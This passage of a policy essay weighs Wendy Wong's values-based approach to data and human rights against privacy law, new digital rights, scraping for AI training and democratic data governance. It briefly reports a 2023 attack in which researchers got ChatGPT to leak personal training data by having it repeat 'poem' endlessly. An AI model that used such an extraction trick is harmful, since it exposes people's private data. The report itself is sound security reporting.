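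The problem is worse because there are billions of data sources, and people usually organise when a group is small enough for each member to feel that their effort counts. Organising also takes time, and people can lose friends over it. Wong proposes that NGOs and social movements take on these burdens.

However, the campaigns against torture and land mines that she takes as models succeeded largely by persuading states to sign treaties and change their laws. A company can listen to its stakeholders and then ignore them, since they cannot vote out its directors, so stakeholders will probably need states to turn their demands into rules. Wong accepts some of this. In a lecture summarised by Carleton University, she called on policymakers as well as citizens to "govern the governors", and her next book is titled *Mirrored States: How to Govern Big Tech*. Her website also lists a *Globe and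 Mail* article from 23 January 2026, "It's time Big Tech is held accountable for governing our lives".

### Have states lost the capacity to act?

Wong writes that states "have ceded" leadership on datafication to Big Tech. The verb suggests a choice, but states could also have lost the ability to lead. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, contains evidence for both views. Governments have lacked the capacity to match technology companies in competition and intellectual property cases, where government lawyers have been "hopelessly outgunned". Governments outside the European Union have also chosen to avoid new AI laws for fear of driving innovation elsewhere.

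American authorities showed in October 2026 that they could still act. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general had sued the company, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News. Neither the suits nor the inquiry had established wrongdoing by then. But an attorney general who sues for a whole state eases the collective-action problem Wong describes, because a public office pays for the case and users don't have to organise it.

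European authorities have also acted against X, which the EU fined 120 million euros in 2025. Digital Watch's *The Grok shock* (2026) reported that in January 2026 people used Grok, the AI tool built into X, to make sexualised images of others without their consent, and that the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act. Shany takes the EU's recent technology laws as a sign that states can regulate even the largest companies if they have the political will to cooperate.

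Canada responded to Grok more slowly. Osman (2026) reported in *Canada takes it slow* that new laws could take years and might provoke the United States. The Tyee (2026) described repeated American threats to retaliate against countries that regulate American technology companies. In 2024, JD Vance had suggested withdrawing support for NATO if the EU regulated X. Wong's contrast between states and companies leaves out that Canada had to worry about a more powerful state as well as Elon Musk's company.

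For the United States and the EU, then, "ceded" is about right, and they can take back much of what they gave up. Marwick (2026) notes in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* that many winners of the American midterm elections had campaigned against Big Tech, and she wants legislators to expand regulators' capacity and pass a comprehensive privacy law. Smaller and poorer countries have a harder time. Su points out that lawsuits do little where courts are weak, and the Rohingya could hardly have relied on Myanmar's government to protect them from Facebook.

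Even the American cases leave a gap that supports Wong's argument. Consumer law mainly protects people as customers, and the complaints against OpenAI are about what it told the public about its product. Claire Madeup bought nothing from the neighbours whose doorbell cameras film her, but she would not have to be anyone's customer to make a human rights claim.

States also have their own reasons to let companies keep collecting data. Police forces have eagerly used Ring's footage and Clearview's database. Su describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to cut care for severely disabled people. Some went hours without food, a toilet or medicine before a court stopped its use. The law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba told The Geek in Review that a handful of companies supply government agencies with data, cloud systems and decision-making tools. A government that depends on these companies may hesitate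 to restrict them.

Campaigners who follow Wong in turning from states towards companies should still hold states responsible. When a police force searches Clearview's database, the company collected the faces, but the state decides whom to arrest, and human rights law already binds the state. In 2020 a British court found that police use of facial recognition had violated human rights and data protection law. In 2021 Canadian privacy authorities ruled against Clearview itself, finding that it had subjected Canadians to mass surveillance. They rejected its argument that Canadian law did not apply to an American company.

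## Reinterpreting the founding values instead of adding new rights

Wong thinks it is a mistake to deal with data one right at a time, even though lawyers can already say a lot about police searches of face databases using existing human rights law. In her book, she complains that policymakers get drawn into fixing specific rights "gone wrong" in the digital age, as if they could "add human rights to emerging technologies and stir".

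Wong prefers this approach because AI's effect on any one right keeps changing, while the values behind the rights should last. Facial recognition shows both the appeal of this idea and a problem with it. As the software makes fewer racial errors, a campaign against it that rests only on the right to non-discrimination loses force, but so does one that rests only on equality, one of Wong's four values. It therefore helps to appeal to several values at once.

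In her summary of the book, Wong also writes that the four values "have changed because of datafication", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they endure. She probably means that the values keep their names but now require different things. But rights can change in this way too, as when judges extended "correspondence" to cover telephone calls. Values differ from rights only in being more general, which lets them survive more change but also means they give judges less guidance.

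### Why privacy, property and erasure fall short

Wong devotes a chapter to three familiar remedies: privacy, property in one's data, and the right to be forgotten. She argues that the source and the collector co-create data, so neither has a full claim to it, and that this hinders all three remedies.

Wong's case against relying on privacy is partly tactical. She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that people who think they have done nothing wrong will respond "So what?", as Claire Madeup's husband does about the doorbell. She also finds it strange to call a face private. Claire's face is not a secret from the neighbour who films her on the pavement.

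This argument works against privacy understood as secrecy, but lawyers use the word more broadly. Amnesty International, in *Violations in the Shell* (2026), notes that the UN Human Rights Committee said in 1988 that the right to privacy covers personal information in data banks, including private ones. The committee has since accepted that the right can protect information available in public areas, so Claire may well have a privacy complaint about the footage. Privacy offers weaker protection against prediction, because even if a woman keeps her affairs to herself, a lender can judge her by what it has learned from people who resemble her.

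Property rights in data look attractive because owners can sell or refuse to sell, but one person's sale can expose somebody else. A woman who sells her genetic profile also sells information about her brother. She hardly owns the profile if he can veto the sale, but her ownership doesn't protect him unless he can. Co-creation alone doesn't rule out property rights, since two people who write a song together can share the copyright.

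The European Union's right to be forgotten lets people demand, in some circumstances, that a company delete their personal data. Suppose a lender has learned from a million customers' records that people who recently changed their phone number tend to repay late. If one customer gets the lender to delete her file, the lender can still apply that pattern to her the next time she asks for a loan.

All three remedies remain useful, and Pennsylvania's courts have shown that erasure can work when somebody knows who holds the copies. But each remedy gives one person a claim over particular records, while much of the harm that worries Wong comes from what collectors learn by combining many people's records.

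### Text and images scraped to train AI

Developers of chatbots and image generators get much of their training material by scraping, which means using software to copy web pages in bulk. Amnesty International cites reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early model behind ChatGPT, on material from Common Crawl, an archive that then covered at least 60 million web domains. The image generator Stable Diffusion relied on a database of links and captions for at least 2.3 billion images.

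Amnesty analyses bulk scraping under existing rights, beginning with privacy. It applies much the same test that Meta's Oversight Board uses for limits on speech, and argues that bulk scraping fails its proportionality requirement because it takes people's personal data indiscriminately, without their knowledge or consent. Google and Meta let users opt out of some training, but opting out does not remove data that scrapers have already taken.

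The report also covers equality, expression and thought. Models reproduce racial and gender stereotypes from their training data. Moderation tools built on these models may remove legitimate posts in languages they handle badly, and chatbots may steer users' beliefs without their noticing. Amnesty International wants states to prohibit standalone generative AI systems built through unlawful scraping, which it defines as bulk collection that lacks safeguards against taking personal data without consent.

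Under that definition, much depends on how well developers filter their data. OpenAI told Amnesty that it excludes sources that aggregate large amounts of personal data and trains its models to refuse requests for private information. Amnesty had not verified this. Refusals had failed before, in 2023, when researchers got ChatGPT to reveal personal data from its training by telling it to repeat the word "poem" endlessly.

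Amnesty's comparison with facial recognition is less convincing because a face database is for identifying individuals, whereas an AI developer wants general patterns from text and usually doesn't care who wrote it. Amnesty also suggests that small, specialised models make mass scraping unnecessary. These may be enough for a narrow task, but they cannot replace the large models that people now use for tasks ranging from legal drafting to programming.

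Other human rights lawyers might reject Amnesty's conclusion altogether. Kate Jones, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House in 2023, argued that human rights law does not require a ban even on facial recognition, provided that its users constrain it properly and have good safety or security reasons for using it. Existing rights are more definite than values, but Amnesty and Jones can still disagree about something as basic as whether those rights require a ban.

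Wong does not apply the four values to scraping in her summary and interviews. Her definitions can be extended to it, though the example and conclusions below are not hers. In a hypothetical case, a woman wrote about her miscarriage on a public forum in 2009, and her post is now in a training set.

Wong's idea of autonomy includes discretion. She told The Creative Process that people talk differently to the police than to their friends, and that data about them can take this choice away. The woman on the forum chose to address others who had lost a pregnancy, but scraping exposed her words to a different audience. Wong's objection is good, but it adds little to Amnesty's complaint about consent.

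Dignity is another reason to treat her post differently from a toaster review, even if both are public and the model never repeats a word of either. Wong says that people should not be treated "as means for profit". Newspapers and biographers also make money from other people's lives, so this cannot be the only test. But her principle supports asking what a piece of writing meant to its author before deciding that anyone may use it.

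Wong uses equality to criticise the imbalance between data sources and data collectors, so equality concerns who gains from the forum as well as whether the model is biased. Equality can also conflict with autonomy. Amnesty International complains that English dominates training data and that models serve speakers of other languages poorly. A developer who wanted to fix this would need more text in those languages, and the quickest way to get it would be to scrape it without asking the writers.

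Of the founding values, community adds the most. The forum was valuable because its members answered one another, and no single member can give or refuse permission for the whole conversation. In 2024 Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google without giving the users a vote, and a right held by each user separately would not have given them one. If the community has an interest of its own, that is a reason to ask its members for permission as a group.

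For a group to control its data, someone would have to speak for it. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) treats Māori control over Māori data as essential to any national approach to AI. Māori can exercise that control through tribal institutions and an 1840 treaty with the Crown, Te Tiriti o Waitangi. An internet forum has only its moderators and the company that owns the site to speak for it.

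### Collecting less

Wong's practical demands start with data minimisation, the principle that companies should collect only the data they need. She would not apply it to fields such as climate science. European law has required minimisation since 2018, but under that law, what a company needs depends on its purpose. A company that wants to build a chatbot that can discuss anything can argue that almost any text serves its purpose.

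Wong says that companies should not collect some data at all. If collecting data violates autonomy and dignity, she told The Creative Process, a company cannot fix that afterwards by making the data private. In a May 2024 article for The Conversation, *To make AI safe, governments must regulate data collection*, she proposed using these two values to decide whether certain kinds of data should exist.

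The EU already has a rule of this kind. Its AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras, which is close to what Clearview does. The ban is workable because it names an activity and a product, whereas a company would have to guess what a ban on collecting "data that violate dignity" covered.

Wong also wants rules on data because she thinks regulating data governs algorithms. Regulators often cannot find out why a model gave a particular answer, but they can inspect what data a company collects. *How to Regulate AI?*, from the American research institute TRAILS, likewise urges US policymakers to regulate AI through data. Its example is the right, in the EU and more than 30 other countries, not to be subject to automated decisions without explicit consent. But that right regulates decisions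 rather than data, and it would bind a lender whatever data the lender used.

Limits on collection have another gap, because a model can infer information that a company is not allowed to collect. A shop that never asks about health can guess from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. Rules on data would have to cover such guesses too, which would make them close to ordinary rules on algorithms.

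### Is data literacy a new right?

Wong does propose what looks like a new right, a right to data literacy. She defines data literacy as understanding why devices do what they do, rather than knowing how to use them. A data-literate person would know that people chose the data and assumptions behind a chatbot's answer. Wong wants schools to teach data literacy and names Estonia as a leader. Since curricula change slowly, she also wants governments to fund libraries to teach it.

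Wong calls data literacy a human right, and Su mentions it alongside proposals for new rights in *New Technologies and the Return to Human Rights* (2023). But Wong argues that it extends the right to education, which is already in Article 26 of the Universal Declaration. This is convincing because data literacy, like arithmetic, can be taught under the state's existing duty to educate pupils and doesn't need a separate right.

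However, Wong has now updated a single right, which is what she warned policymakers against. Autonomy explains why children should learn about data, but the right to education is what a parent could invoke if a school refused to teach it. She seems to need specific rights to support specific demands.

Literacy is also a limited remedy. Claire Madeup is a former software developer, but understanding the cameras does not help her avoid them. Wong would say that people have to understand a problem before they can organise against it. Amnesty International and the New Zealand Human Rights Commission recommend similar education, and companies have little reason to resist it. When Amnesty asked Microsoft about local opposition to its data centres, the company replied in part that it supports digital skills training.

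### New rights, or better use of old ones

Yuval Shany and fellow legal scholar Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky had already argued for new digital rights. Shany's *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025) proposes seven rights, covering access to AI, privacy, bias, transparency, manipulation, human decisions and accountability. Some elaborate existing rights, but a right to a human decision would be largely new. Current law may require a human in court proceedings or where a machine's treatment would be degrading, but it offers little to someone turned down for a flat by software.

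Judges could interpret older rights more broadly to cover such a person. Shany objects that this creates "mega-rights", such as privacy, that are hard to define or apply. He also argues that elected bodies have a better claim than judges to decide what people are entitled to. He would extend discrimination law beyond its traditional categories as well, because AI systems rely so heavily on proxies. This could protect borrowers whom a lender groups together because they apply late at night, which is more than Wong offers them.

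Su notes that the legal scholar Nita Farahany has proposed a right to cognitive liberty in response to AI-powered devices that work with the brain. Freedom of thought is already a right, and it is absolute, so no emergency can justify a state's interference with it. That may be a reason to want another right, because judges are likely to read freedom of thought narrowly. If it covered every attempt to influence people, it would outlaw advertising. Shany's proposed right against manipulation would permit exceptions, so it could cover milder forms of influence.

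Wong could accept much of this. Shany worries about reinterpretation by judges, but Wong is writing for campaigners, who would have to persuade legislators. He also defends new rights partly by arguing that they are close to dignity, liberty and solidarity, which are nearly the words Cassin used. His list would not be enforceable at first either. The experts he consulted thought a global treaty unlikely, so he recommends starting with a non-binding text, as the UN did in 1948.

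Others think it is more important to use existing law better than to add to it. Elizabeth Renieris argues in *Beyond Data* (2023) that lawmakers have spent fifty years protecting data and forgotten to protect people. She wants them to draw on the whole range of human rights, though she leaves room for new ones. Su agrees that existing rights apply to AI but thinks the book gives too little detail about how they apply.

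In her Chatham House paper, Jones writes that courts give no remedies for breaches of ethics, and that companies can adopt ethical principles mainly for their reputation. Judges have used human rights tests for decades and can adapt them, as the European Court of Human Rights did for the bulk interception of online messages. Jones's objection to AI ethics also applies to Wong's values. Companies can adopt the language of those values, as Meta does in calling the rules on its platforms "Community Standards".

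The New Zealand Human Rights Commission concluded in August 2026 that the country did not need an entirely new framework, but it found gaps in the law on sexual deepfakes, smart glasses that record passers-by, and the liability of foreign technology companies. Its position is a sensible middle course in which the rights stay as they are and Parliament writes new rules to give effect to them.

### Democratic control of data

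The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, doubts that individual rights can protect people from harmful uses of data at all. Like Wong, she stresses that companies use data to group people, and she adds that the results also affect people who never supplied any data. If thousands of people agree to give an insurer the readings from their fitness trackers, the insurer may learn enough to raise the premium of someone who never owned a tracker and had no part in the agreement.

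Neither data ownership nor stronger protection for each user's dignity would help this person. Viljoen concludes that democratic institutions that can weigh the interests of everyone affected should govern data. These institutions could also approve valuable uses, such as medical research, that individual refusals might block. She considers the inequality that data produce wrong in itself, even when nobody has lost autonomy.

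Two of Wong's values, equality and community, fit Viljoen's argument well. But Wong says much less about institutions. She holds that data stakeholders are entitled to a say, though it is unclear where they would express their views or who would tally them.

Her best reply is that democratic control needs limits. The residents of the Madeups' street could vote for more cameras. Many of the people filmed would have no vote, because they only walk through on the way to work or a bar. Rights protect people from majorities as well as from companies, and a data assembly would need some rule about what it may not do to outsiders.

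### What a court can do with a value

Even with a good forum, the values can conflict, and Wong does not rank them. Claire and her husband both appeal to community, but he likes the cameras because neighbours look out for one another's children, while she finds that the cameras make the street oppressive. Wong could borrow the proportionality test from rights law and ask whether a camera aimed only at the doorstep would be enough. But that would not go beyond existing law. In 2014 the EU's highest court held that data protection law applies to a home security camera that also films the public street.

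Courts can base rulings on founding values if a constitution lets them. In 1983 Germany's Constitutional Court considered a national census that many citizens opposed. Although the constitution did not mention data, the court relied on human dignity and the free development of personality to recognise a right to "informational self-determination", and struck down parts of the census law. This is probably the best precedent for Wong's method, since the judges started from founding values and derived a right that people could enforce.

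However, they did it by recognising a new right, so the choice between reinterpreting values and adding rights is less stark than Wong suggests. The new right also gave individuals control over their personal data, and Viljoen thinks rights of that kind cannot deal with what collectors learn about groups. No comparable judgment yet supports community, the value that adds most to the case against scraping.
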